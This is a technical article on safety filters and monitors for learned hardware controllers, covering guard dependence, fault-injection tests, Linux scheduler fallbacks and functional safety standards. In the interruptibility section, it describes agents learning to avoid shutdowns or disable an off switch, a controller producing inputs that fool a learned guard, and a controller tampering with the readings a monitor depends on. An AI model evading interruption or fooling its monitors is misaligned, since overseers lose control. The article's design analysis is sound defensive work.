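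The choice is clearer for a model of the machine, which has to learn from executed actions or it will get the physics wrong. During a trip, the example board cools at minimum power for 15 seconds. If the log records a controller's requests for 20 W during that time, the model will learn that full power cools the board. This could be a serious problem for systems like ZeroDVFS, whose controller trains partly on a model's predictions. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids it by recording proposed actions for the controller and executed actions for the model separately.

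Deleting the overridden steps isn't a safe solution either. If the log stops at every trip, it includes the seconds of fast operation before each trip but not the slow operation after it, so full power looks better than it is.

### When the guard hides the difference between actions

At 64 °C, the example board's shield turns requests for 15, 18 and 20 W into the same 14.9 W. The board does the same thing each time, so the controller can't learn from the result that 15 W was nearly right and 20 W was far off. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*.

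The usual remedy is to penalise the controller in proportion to the size of the correction. A request for 20 W then incurs a larger penalty than one for 15 W, so training favours requests closer to the safe range.

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that four out of ten training runs without a penalty stalled from the start, because the critic came to value all actions equally and the controller had nothing to learn from. With a penalty, none of the runs stalled when the critic was trained on proposed actions, and one stalled when it was trained on executed actions. Ten runs are too few to say much about the difference between none and one, but the results suggest that the penalty helps.

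Markgraf and colleagues also compared two ways of including the filter in training. Designers can treat it as part of the environment, or build it into the controller as a final layer and train through it. Their theory and experiments show that aliasing does more harm in the second design, though with suitable remedies that design can match or beat the first.

Despite these problems, a filter doesn't have to lower the best performance a controller can reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller can ignore safety, train entirely behind a filter and still reach the best policy that respects the limits. The filter has to stay in place afterwards, since the controller never learned to be safe without it. The proof also covers only what a controller can eventually reach, so it doesn't guarantee that a training run won't stall before then.

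### Dependence on the guard

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough test of whether controllers come to depend on the guard, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 controllers on three simulated tasks, which were balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. They varied the type of guard, the action recorded, whether overrides brought a penalty, and the learning algorithm, which was either PPO (on-policy) or SAC (off-policy). They trained each combination ten times with different random seeds, then tested every controller 100 times with the guard on and 100 times with it off.

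The table shows how often the PPO controllers docked successfully after training with a guard that simulates its backup controller.

| Task | Penalty for overrides | Success with guard on | Success with guard off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, the same kinds of controller succeeded every time, with or without the guard. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a guard always risks making the controller dependent on it, but that whether this happens is partly down to the random seed. A penalty made dependence less likely.

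A controller can also depend on the guard even when removing it barely changes the success rate. With another type of guard, which uses a safe region calculated in advance, controllers trained without a penalty completed the 2D docking task 85% of the time with the guard on and 83% with it off. But the guard overrode them in about 242 of 349 steps per run, and when it was off, they broke the safety limits in about 155 of 230 steps. Controllers trained with a penalty succeeded slightly more often, and overrides and violations each fell to about one step per run.

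Recording the executed action without a penalty worked very badly with PPO. In 2D docking with the calculated safe region, none of the test runs succeeded. On the pendulum, the pole stayed within its limits for all 200 steps with the guard, but for only 65 on average without it.

Hamilton and colleagues found that the best overall method was to train without any guard and penalise safety violations. This is acceptable only in simulation, or where violations do no damage. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend a guard with a penalty. They ranked the methods by performance with the guard off, which matters less for a machine that will always have one. The SAC results for docking are of little use, since those controllers almost never docked, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the reward with PPO in mind.

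There is reason to be careful with claims that guards speed up learning. When earlier studies were repeated with the original code but without unfair advantages, such as easier starting positions for the guarded controller, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

Hamilton and colleagues left open how large the penalty should be, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues later tested this. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight behind a safety filter, with different penalty weights, and scored it out of 250. With weights of 0.1 and 1, the drone scored about 213 with the filter but only 11 and 31 without it. With a weight of 10, it scored 211 with or without the filter. With a weight of 100, it also no longer depended on the filter, but its score fell to 202.

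The best score with the filter therefore came from a controller that could hardly fly without it. That may be acceptable if the filter never fails, but a weight of 10 lowers the score by less than 2% and produces a controller that still works if the filter fails. The filter is still needed, because all the controllers broke some limits without it.

With the filter, the drone broke its limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% when it trained without a filter or a penalty for violations. On a real drone, controllers trained in simulation with the filter scored up to 20% higher than those trained without it. Most of that advantage disappeared when the unfiltered training included the penalty. The best scores, out of 375, were 316 with the filter and 312 with the penalty alone.

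Newer papers also report benefits. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a controller for a drifting car learned faster with a filter, and the filter made fewer corrections as training went on. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers that also choose how long to wait before their next command. Removing the guard and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart balancing a pole. Since the experiment removed the guard and the penalty together, it doesn't show which of them helped.

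### Does the controller learn to avoid interruptions?

An override can also change what the controller tries to do. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is often, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Its designers wanted it to fetch boxes, but it earns nothing from the interrupted trips, so it learns to stay indoors, and a more capable machine might learn to disable its off switch.

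Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if it ends up behaving as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens can depend on one term in the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward r to the discounted value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (value of the best possible next action)
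- Sarsa: r + γ · (value of the next action actually taken)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the example board has only a limit monitor, and the controller requests 20 W at 64 °C. The board passes 65 °C, the monitor trips, and the chip runs at minimum speed for 15 seconds. Sarsa includes those slow seconds in the value of the request, so it learns to request less power. Q-learning calculates the value as if the best action came next, so the trip doesn't lower it and the controller keeps requesting 20 W.

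Designers don't want a controller to learn from off-switch interruptions, but they usually do want it to learn from temperature trips, because otherwise it will keep causing them. A Q-learning controller therefore needs a separate penalty for heat or for trips.

The proof for Q-learning also requires the learner to keep exploring, so some interruptions must fail to take effect, though these failures can become rarer over time. A temperature monitor doesn't meet this condition, because it has to interrupt the controller every time it trips.

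Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that one version of Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, ignores overrides just as Q-learning, an off-policy one, does. That version calculates the next value from the action its own policy would have chosen, not the one the guard executed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is therefore too simple in explaining algorithms' different responses to overrides by whether they are on-policy or off-policy. Algorithms that try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward take full account of overrides.

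*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to several learners. This matters for a system like ZeroDVFS, where one agent sets the speed and another picks the cores, because overriding one changes the conditions under which the other learns.

A controller that takes account of overrides may learn to avoid them in ways its designers didn't intend. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the guard was itself a trained model, and the controller learned to produce inputs that fooled the guard. If the example board's controller can only set the power, it can avoid trips only by keeping the board cooler. If it can also change the temperature reading or the threshold, a penalty for trips could train it to do that instead. Designers who penalise trips should therefore make sure that the controller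 can't write to anything the monitor depends on.

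## What happens in tests when the learned controller fails, and which harms does a temperature limit miss?

When researchers deliberately break a learned controller, simple safeguards usually keep the damage small, though the published tests cover only a few kinds of fault. In the best-documented case, a broken controller raised power use by 18% with a safeguard and by 268% without it. A controller can also miss deadlines, waste energy, wear out the chip or cause calculation errors while the temperature stays within its limit.

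### SOL and its three agents

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for learned controllers on Microsoft's Azure cloud servers. These servers run management programs, called agents, alongside customers' virtual machines. Wang and colleagues counted 77 agents and judged that 35% could benefit from learning on the server itself, which none of them did at the time.

Agents have lower priority than customers' work, so a learned agent can lose its processor time when the server is busiest. SOL therefore splits each agent into two loops that run in separate threads. The *model* loop collects data, trains the model and makes predictions that each have an expiry time. The *actuator* loop changes the server's settings. If no fresh prediction arrives within a set time, the actuator loop takes a safe action.

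Each loop has its own safeguards. The model loop checks every reading before learning from it, and regularly tests the model's accuracy. If the accuracy is poor, SOL sends the actuator a cautious default instead of the model's prediction, but the model keeps training, so its accuracy may recover. The actuator's safeguard measures the effect on the server independently of the model. If the effect is bad enough, the actuator undoes its changes and stops acting until the problem clears. Operators can also call a clean-up function that kills the agent and restores the normal settings, even if the agent has crashed or hung.

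Wang and colleagues built three agents this way:

- *SmartOverclock* raises the processor's speed when a program would benefit.
- *SmartHarvest* lends out processor cores that customers have paid for but aren't using, and returns them when the customers need them.
- *SmartMemory* moves less-used data to slower, cheaper memory.

### Breaking the overclocking agent

SmartOverclock chooses a clock speed of 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 GHz once a second. It can't see inside customers' virtual machines, so it counts the instructions the processor completes per second. If a faster clock doesn't raise that number, the extra power is probably wasted. The agent uses Q-learning and makes one choice in ten at random to keep testing the alternatives.

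These are its trip and re-enable rules:

| Problem | What triggers the safeguard | Response | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | A reading outside the possible range | Discard the reading | At the next valid reading |
| Poor model | Over ten seconds, overclocking earns too little reward compared with 1.5 GHz | Use 1.5 GHz, apart from random trials | When the average recovers |
| Delay | No valid prediction for 5 seconds | Use 1.5 GHz | When a fresh prediction arrives |
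| Idle program | The 90th percentile of processor activity over 100 seconds is too low | Use 1.5 GHz on all cores | When the percentile rises again |

The rule for idle programs trips slowly and resets quickly. It trips when activity has been low for at least 90% of the last 100 seconds, so a busy program must be idle for about 90 seconds first. About 10 seconds of renewed activity then reset it. This is reasonable when waiting only wastes some electricity. A temperature monitor needs to trip quickly and reset slowly, since the example board can go from its trip threshold to its limit in 2.7 seconds.

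Wang and colleagues then injected faults and compared the agent with and without the relevant safeguard:

| Injected fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings are out of range | 17% lower performance | No loss of performance |
| The model always picks the highest speed, while the program is waiting for a disk | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| The model stalls for 30 seconds just as the program goes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |

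The 18% probably includes the time it takes to detect the broken model. There is also little evidence to justify re-enabling the model. If the random trials choose among the three speeds equally often, about half of the ten-second periods at the default speed contain no overclocking. The safeguard might then re-enable a model that is still broken and have to detect the failure again.

The same broken model did no visible harm to a storage program that always benefits from a faster clock. In a test with only that program, the controller would have seemed to work properly, although the program's needs could change at any time.

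All these safeguards are software. The framework runs in the same process as the agent, so if that process crashes, the model and its safeguards stop together. Something outside the process then has to call the clean-up function. The reported experiments covered bad data, bad models and delays, but not a crashed process or a failed hypervisor. They also provide little evidence about hardware damage, because "overclocking" to 2.3 GHz kept the test processor within its normal range, which extends to 2.6 GHz.

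### Faults in the other two agents

SmartHarvest shows how plausible data can mislead a model. When customers use every core they have, the usage readings don't show whether they could have used more. A model that learns from those readings predicts too little demand, and the agent lends out cores that customers need. In tests, this raised the 99th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, by as much as 40%. Discarding those readings kept the increase well below 10%.

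A one-second stall in the model also increased response times by up to 30% when the agent waited for a prediction. SOL's actuator returned all the borrowed cores instead of waiting, which cut the increase to as little as a third of its size.

Wang and colleagues tested SmartMemory on a program designed to be hard to learn, which alternated between 150 seconds of work and 80 seconds of sleep. The target was to serve at least 80% of memory accesses from fast memory. The agent met this target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them.

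With only the actuator's safeguard, one run of bad predictions caused a violation that took several minutes to fix. Adding the model check prevented the violation by rejecting the predictions before the agent acted on them. This is good evidence for using both checks, but a target missed 10% of the time is far from a hard bound.

### Guardrails inside the operating system

SOL's checks belong to individual agents, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole machine, such as "no program waits too long for the processor". *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and proposes *guardrails*, rules that the operating system's kernel enforces. Each guardrail states a property to check, when to check it and what to do if the check fails. The system could log the problem, switch to a conventional policy, retrain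 the model, or lower the priority of some programs or kill them.

In one example, a guardrail monitors LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a solid-state drive will respond slowly. If LinnOS predicts a delay, the system sends the request to another drive that holds a copy of the data. A *false submit* occurs when the model wrongly predicts a fast response and the request goes to a slow drive. Once a second, the guardrail checks whether the false-submit rate is above 5%. If so, it turns off the model and the system returns to its default behaviour.

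Saxena and colleagues measured only the moving average of the drives' response times, which was lower after the guardrail tripped than in a run without the guardrail. They report no measurements of false trips or of the overhead of checking. The rest of the paper is a proposal, including the automatic translation of rules into kernel code and the use of guardrails for other parts of the operating system.

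The example rule also has no re-enable condition. Adding "turn the model back on when false submits fall below 5%" wouldn't work, because a model that is switched off makes no false submits. The rate would fall to zero and the system would turn the model back on immediately, whether or not it had been repaired. The system would have to run the model in shadow mode and score its predictions.

SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an overview of the wider project behind the guardrails, still cites the 2025 proposal for run-time monitoring. The team's 2026 follow-ups, Canopy and Galileo, instead use formal verification to guide the training of controllers for network traffic and cloud services. This could make failures rarer, but it doesn't replace a monitor. Saxena and colleagues point out that verification relies on a model of the system, which may differ from the system's actual behavior.

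### Schedulers that Linux can eject

Linux already has a watchdog for one kind of software failure. Its sched_ext framework lets engineers load their own scheduler without rebuilding the kernel. The kernel checks the scheduler's code before loading it. If tasks later stall, the framework can eject the scheduler and fall back to the default one.

This protection is useful because people have started to let language models write schedulers. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) describes an early trial in which a coding agent made three attempts to write a simple scheduler and succeeded once, after 33 minutes. The agent needed administrator rights, could crash the system during testing and had no fallback.

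A scheduler can pass every check on its code and still be harmful. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *MorphSched* that a language model told only to speed up one program may write a scheduler that starves the others, which can trigger the sched_ext watchdog or stall the whole machine. Their system therefore also scores how much background work gets done and rejects any scheduler that lets it fall too far. The resulting schedulers ran stably in 120 test configurations and improved the main performance measure by 26.5% on average, but those runs didn't test the watchdog.

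Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh (2026), in *AKTS*, tested a fallback in sched_ext. In their design, the kernel checks a small library of scheduling policies in advance, and a language model only chooses a policy by number. They simulated an invalid choice by selecting an empty slot. All 60,217 calls to the scheduler then used Linux's default method for choosing a processor core, and every test program finished normally.

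A small model gave an invalid choice in 16 of 48 trials. With a stronger prompt, it and two larger models always gave a valid number, but each model gave the same number under high and low load, so it was right only half the time. The fallback can't catch this error, because a valid number selects a working policy even when that policy is wrong for the load. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh have designed a guard in the kernel that could reset a bad choice, but they haven't built it.

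### ZeroDVFS's untested daemon

Pivezhandi and colleagues report no test in which ZeroDVFS's temperature daemon tripped, and their benchmarks ran too cool to trigger it. The daemon may well work, since its rules are simple, but the only evidence for its guarantee is its design.

Researchers could easily run a basic test by disconnecting the fan, replacing the learned controller with a program that always requests full speed, and recording the peak temperature. They could then repeat the test with the controller frozen, with every core busy at high priority, and with a temperature sensor stuck at 45 °C. The stuck sensor should keep the daemon from detecting overheating, so that test would show whether the chip's own protection activates.

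### Harms below the temperature limit

Even a daemon that passed all these tests would protect only against heat. The table lists other harms, the extra monitor each one needs, and whether that monitor can provide a hard bound.

| Harm | Extra monitor | Is a hard bound possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines | A timer that compares the work left with the time left | Yes, if engineers know the longest running time and allow for trips |
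| Wasted energy | An energy meter with a budget | On energy used, but not on waste |
| Ageing | A counter of stress from voltage and heat | Only on estimated wear |
| Thermal cycling | A counter of temperature swings | On swings that the controller causes |
| Calculation errors | A fixed list of voltage and frequency pairs, with timing detectors as a backup | Yes, if the list suits the chip at its oldest and in the worst conditions |
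| Loss of service from repeated trips | A trip counter that can lock out the controller | Yes, on the number of trips |

### Missed deadlines

ZeroDVFS's rewards favour short running times, low energy use and low temperatures, but they don't include deadlines. Pivezhandi and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong description from the language model could lead the controller to choose too low a speed, and that the system has no way to rescue the late task. Their example is a memory-limited program that the language model describes as compute-limited. The reverse mistake seems more dangerous, because the controller would slow down a program that needs a fast clock.

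Missing a deadline can be as serious as overheating. SIGOPS gives the example of a robot that navigated well until someone started an object-detection program alongside the navigation software. The operating system's conventional scheduler began to miss the navigation controller's deadlines, and the controller failed catastrophically.

A deadline monitor can work much like a temperature monitor. It switches to top speed at the last moment when top speed would still finish the job in time. Suppose a job on the example board takes at most 6 seconds at top speed and has to finish within 9. If the learned controller runs it at 60% of top speed, the monitor has to switch by 7.5 seconds, when the remaining work would take up to 1.5 seconds at top speed and the deadline is 1.5 seconds away.

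This fallback heats the chip, and the temperature monitor's fallback slows the chip down. If the board trips just as the job starts, the chip runs at 53% of top speed for the next 15.3 seconds. The job then takes 11.3 seconds and misses its deadline because of the temperature monitor.

To guarantee both limits, engineers must ensure that the job can finish on time without causing a trip. On this board, they could run the job at a fixed 10 W. In 25 °C air, the temperature would never rise above 65 °C, and the job would take at most 7.6 seconds. The guarantee still depends on the 6-second figure, and a program's longest possible running time can be hard to establish.

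### Wasted energy

SmartOverclock's broken model wasted power without any reported overheating, and a faulty controller could do the same on the example board. If it holds the board at 9.9 W when 3 W would be enough, it uses more than three times the energy needed. The temperature monitor never trips, because the board settles at 64.6 °C.

A monitor with an energy meter can enforce a budget. Suppose the board may use 150 watt-hours a day and its minimum power is 3 W. The monitor switches the board to minimum power once the remaining budget is just enough to run at 3 W for the rest of the day. With the controller stuck at 9.9 W, this would happen after 11.3 hours.

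This is a hard bound on energy used, provided the meter is accurate and the minimum power is 3 W. A meter can't put a hard bound on wasted energy, because it doesn't measure how much energy the work needed. SmartOverclock's activity check estimates that amount, but the estimate can be wrong.

### Ageing and thermal cycles

Over the years, heat and voltage change a chip's transistors and slow its circuits. Manufacturers allow for this by rating a new chip well below the speed it could reach. Electronic Design's *Aging-Aware Dynamic Frequency Management for Modern FinFET FPGAs* describes ARES, a learned controller that uses this spare speed while the chip is young and slows the chip as it ages. Its reward includes a penalty for ageing. Without one, a simple learned controller would always run the chip at maximum speed and voltage.

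ARES estimates wear with a counter that adds up the stress from voltage and temperature. The budget allows the voltage at which the chip's transistors switch on to shift by 40 millivolts over the chip's rated life.

A monitor has to compare the estimated shift with the expected ageing curve, because ageing is fastest at the start. For one of the two main ageing processes, the shift grows with time raised to a power between 0.14 and 0.18, so at constant stress 66 to 72% of a ten-year shift occurs in the first year. A monitor that allowed a tenth of the budget each year, or 4 millivolts, would trip early on a healthy chip.

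In the reported results, the controller does 1.46 times the work of a chip at its fixed rating and uses 0.66 times the energy per operation. However, the training and ageing results come from simulation. The hardware test checked only that the control loop was fast enough, and measuring real chips over long periods is future work. An employee of Altera, which makes FPGAs, wrote the article.

ARES also has a hardware watchdog timer. If the controller sends no "still alive" signal for 100 milliseconds, the chip returns to its fixed rating. Electronic Design says the fallback should also take over if the speed keeps oscillating or the chip's ageing departs from the model. A timer can't detect either problem, so detecting them requires another monitor, which the article doesn't specify.

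A stress counter can place a hard limit on a chip's estimated wear, but actual wear can exceed that limit if the ageing model underestimates it for that chip.

Repeated heating and cooling causes a different kind of wear. The materials in a chip and its solder joints expand by different amounts, and the repeated strain can crack them. If the example board's controller is stuck at full power, the temperature monitor itself produces a 15-degree swing about 4,000 times a day, or nearly 1.5 million times a year. A controller could also make the temperature swing between 40 and 64 °C without tripping the monitor.

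A monitor for temperature swings would count them, measure their size, and limit how often the controller may raise the power. If it allows one increase every ten minutes, the controller can cause at most 144 heating cycles a day. The workload can still cause more by starting and stopping.

### Wrong results from a cool chip

If the voltage is too low for the clock speed, signals don't settle in time and the chip can produce wrong results. A temperature monitor won't detect this, because lowering the voltage also cools the chip.

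Age makes this harder to avoid. Electronic Design gives the example of a circuit with a fixed rating of 450 MHz that can run at 720 MHz when new but only 500 MHz after five years. A controller that kept running it at 720 MHz would eventually cause errors.

ARES uses detectors inside the chip that raise a flag when a signal arrives too late, and the controller reduces the speed in response to any flag. But the controller reads its sensors only every 10 milliseconds, so at 720 MHz, up to 7.2 million clock cycles could pass before it reacts. The system would need to discard or repeat any work from that period. The detectors can also miss errors on circuits they don't cover.

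A fixed list of permitted voltage and frequency pairs gives a stronger guarantee. Hardware or protected firmware would reject any other pair. It would also raise the voltage before raising the frequency, and lower the frequency before lowering the voltage. The guarantee holds if every pair is safe for the chip at the end of its life and in the worst operating conditions, but such a list gives up the extra speed that ARES is meant to recover. On many processors, a learned controller chooses only the frequency and trusted software sets the matching voltage, which avoids most of the problem.

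### Loss of service and conflicting monitors

Repeated trips slow the example board even though it stays within its temperature limit. A trip counter with a lockout puts a hard limit on the number of trips, but if the lockout leaves the board at minimum power, the chip runs even slower than it did with the trips. The lockout therefore needs a better long-term fallback, such as a conventional governor with a 9 W cap.

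Performance can also fall without tripping the thermal cut-off. The bad readings that reduced SmartOverclock's performance by 17% would not have triggered a temperature monitor. To detect such a loss, a monitor has to compare the learned controller's performance with that of a conventional one, for example by switching between them for short periods. This comparison is statistical, so it can't guarantee a limit on lost performance, although a deadline monitor can protect individual jobs.

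Each extra monitor can also cause trips. Saxena and colleagues list this as an open problem, warning that one guardrail's correction could violate another's rule and make the system oscillate between them. On the example board, a deadline monitor could raise the speed until the temperature monitor trips, then raise it again as soon as the board cools.

Designers can prevent this by giving the monitors a fixed order of priority. If temperature comes first, the deadline monitor can request full speed only while the temperature monitor allows it, and has to report when a job will be late. That order is probably right for a background task, but when a robot has to stop before it hits someone, finishing the calculation may matter more than protecting the chip.

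## How do safety standards treat a learned controller behind a conventional monitor?

Safety standards generally let a manufacturer use a learned controller if a simpler, conventional part keeps the machine safe. The strict requirements then apply to the conventional part, and the learned controller has to meet less strict ones or none. The manufacturer must show that the conventional part works without the learned controller's help and estimate how often it will have to intervene.

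Safety standards follow the same reasoning as the Simplex architecture, but add *integrity levels*, which specify how reliable a protective function must be.

### The same idea in different industries

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. It distinguishes a machine's ordinary control system from its *safety functions*, which put the machine in a safe state or keep it there when a specific danger arises. On the example board, the learned governor belongs to the control system and the thermal cut-off performs a safety function.

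The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure depends on the *demand rate*, how often the safety function has to act. A function in low-demand mode acts at most once a year.

| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
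| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The ordinary control system doesn't need a safety integrity level (SIL), but without one, the manufacturer can't claim that the system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

German carmakers use a three-level monitoring concept called E-Gas for engine control units. Level 1 runs the engine, and a learned controller would belong there. Level 2 checks Level 1, for example by comparing the engine's torque with the maximum allowed for the driver's pedal position. Level 3 checks the computer, using a separate chip that sends it test questions and can shut off the engine's actuators if the answers are wrong.

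The car safety standard ISO 26262 has its own levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, and lets engineers divide a requirement between independent parts, which it calls *decomposition*. Two parts can share an ASIL D requirement as B and B or as C and A, or one part can meet all of D while the other needs only ordinary quality management. The last split suits a learned controller best, with the controller as the part that needs only quality management, because developing a neural network even to ASIL B would be hard. The monitor then has to meet ASIL D by itself, so this split doesn't make it any cheaper to develop.

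For aircraft, ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor switches from a complex function to a recovery function. Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance removes the need to design the main controller to traditional safety standards, but that some confidence in that controller is still needed. Commercial aviation allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, so the monitor may fail only once in a billion rescues if the main controller needs rescuing every hour, or once in a million if it needs rescuing every 1,000 hours.

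IEC 60730, the standard for automatic controls in appliances, has three classes of control function. Class A functions are those the appliance's safety does not depend on. Class B functions keep the appliance from becoming unsafe, and Class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions. A learned oven thermostat could therefore be Class A, as long as a separate Class B or C cut-out prevents dangerous overheating.

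### Guidance written for AI

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't yet cover AI and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

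TR 5469 favors designs that can tolerate a failure over designs that only improve the AI. The backup can be another controller or a power cut-off. The monitor can also use AI, but then the manufacturer has to justify the monitor's independence from the main system. For machines with momentum, the monitor must switch to the backup while the machine can still reach a safe state, which is the idea behind the recoverable set. TR 5469 also warns that simple output limits can be so tight that the learned controller ends up imitating the limiter and loses its advantage.

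It classifies AI by how the machine uses it:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of the safety system.
- **Level B:** engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system.
- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **Level D:** the AI is outside the safety function and can't affect it, because of segregation and limits on its behaviour.

A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III.

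At Level D, existing standards are enough for a learned governor, whatever its technology class, and it may keep learning while in use. At Level C, it has to finish learning during development, and Class III technology has no recognised route to approval.

TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A governor that can overheat the board does this to the thermal cut-off. A hypervisor, one of TR 5469's examples of separation, could stop the governor from tampering with the cut-off but not from running the chip hot. Reaching Level D therefore seems to require limiting the governor's behaviour as well as separating it from the cut-off. ZeroDVFS, which keeps learning on a new board, would not fit Level C.

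TR 5469 offers information rather than requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing by the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements, including requirements for conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

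### A worked case

Suppose a manufacturer puts the example board in a delivery robot, next to a battery that could catch fire if the board exceeds 70 °C. The board has a learned governor, a daemon that trips at 65 °C, and a separate microcontroller that forces minimum power at 67 °C. The manufacturer wants to claim that the microcontroller performs the safety function. The board and the failure rates below are invented.

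The manufacturer first has to show that the microcontroller is independent, with its own sensor, power supply and way of cutting the power. A shared part that failed could cause overheating and disable the cut-off at the same time. If a shared voltage regulator failed this way once in a million hours, each robot would have a fire about every 114 years, however reliable the rest of the cut-off was.

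The next piece of evidence is the rate of hidden failures that would stop the cut-off from acting. Suppose data on the cut-off's parts give a rate λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure every 228 years. This rate covers only random hardware faults. A bug in the microcontroller's code would be in every robot from the start, so the evidence against bugs has to come from careful development, reviews and testing.

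A hidden failure lasts until a test finds it or the board overheats. Engineers call such a check a *proof test*. With tests every T hours, the average chance that the cut-off has failed when needed is about

λT/2

For a yearly test, this is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760/2 = 0.0022, or one in about 460, which is within the SIL 2 range. The test has to cover the whole chain by warming the sensor and checking that the board's power drops. Sending the microcontroller a false reading wouldn't detect a sensor that had come loose from the board.

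The manufacturer also has to estimate the demand rate D. Without a SIL for the governor, the lowest rate it can claim is about one dangerous failure every 11 years. Trial data can support a claim close to this. If demands occur at random at a constant rate, 30 board-years without a demand show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one every ten years. This evidence applies only to the tested version of the governor under similar conditions, so the manufacturer has to estimate the demand rate again after any retraining.

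These figures together give the rate of fires per robot:

λ · [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

The part in square brackets is the share of cut-off failures that overheating exposes before the next proof test does. The table assumes that every missed demand causes a fire.

| Demands on the cut-off | Years between fires with a yearly test | Years between fires with a monthly test |
|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 4,700 | 55,000 |
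| One a year | 620 | 5,600 |
| One a month | 250 | 620 |
| 4,000 a day | 230 | 230 |

These figures are for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots tested yearly would have a fire about every five years even in the best case, so the manufacturer would probably want more frequent tests or a second cut-off.

### When the governor trips the cut-off too often

One objection is that the robot's safety still depends on a governor that nobody has verified. With the same cut-off, tested yearly, a governor that places a demand on it once a month leads to about 19 times as many fires as one that does so once every ten years.

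The manufacturer can respond by limiting the demand rate. The daemon should handle most overheating before the cut-off has to act, but the manufacturer can't rely on it heavily because it depends on the same kernel as the governor. A latched trip is more dependable, since a stuck governor then causes only one demand. With a 9 W power cap, the governor couldn't trigger a working cut-off in 25 °C air, but the manufacturer would also have to verify the cap.

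The manufacturer can also count demands. If the safety calculation assumes one demand every ten years and a robot records two in a month, the robot should switch to its conventional governor until someone finds the cause. Recording trips across the fleet would show whether a new version of the learned governor is worse than the old one.

A manufacturer can also design for constant demand from the start. The bottom row of the table has a floor of about 230 years because a fire can't happen until the cut-off fails. If the manufacturer finds that floor acceptable, it doesn't need to know the demand rate, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour is still SIL 2 in high-demand mode. But frequent use can wear out the cut-off. If it used a relay rated for 100,000 operations, 4,000 trips a day would reach that limit in 25 days. Proof tests would hardly help, because the board would overheat again within seconds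 of the cut-off failing.

### Safety components in European law

European law also distinguishes safety functions from ordinary control, but two of its main laws define a *safety component* differently.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a safety component as one that is meant to perform a safety function, is sold separately, and would endanger people if it failed. The machine must also be able to function without the component or with a normal one in its place. A learned governor built into the robot for efficiency doesn't meet this definition.

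The Machinery Regulation also lists products that need stricter assessment. Part A of the list includes safety components, and systems built into machines, that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to ensure safety functions. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess everything in Part A. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale. Part B lists "logic units to ensure safety functions", which could include the conventional cut-off if a supplier sold it separately.

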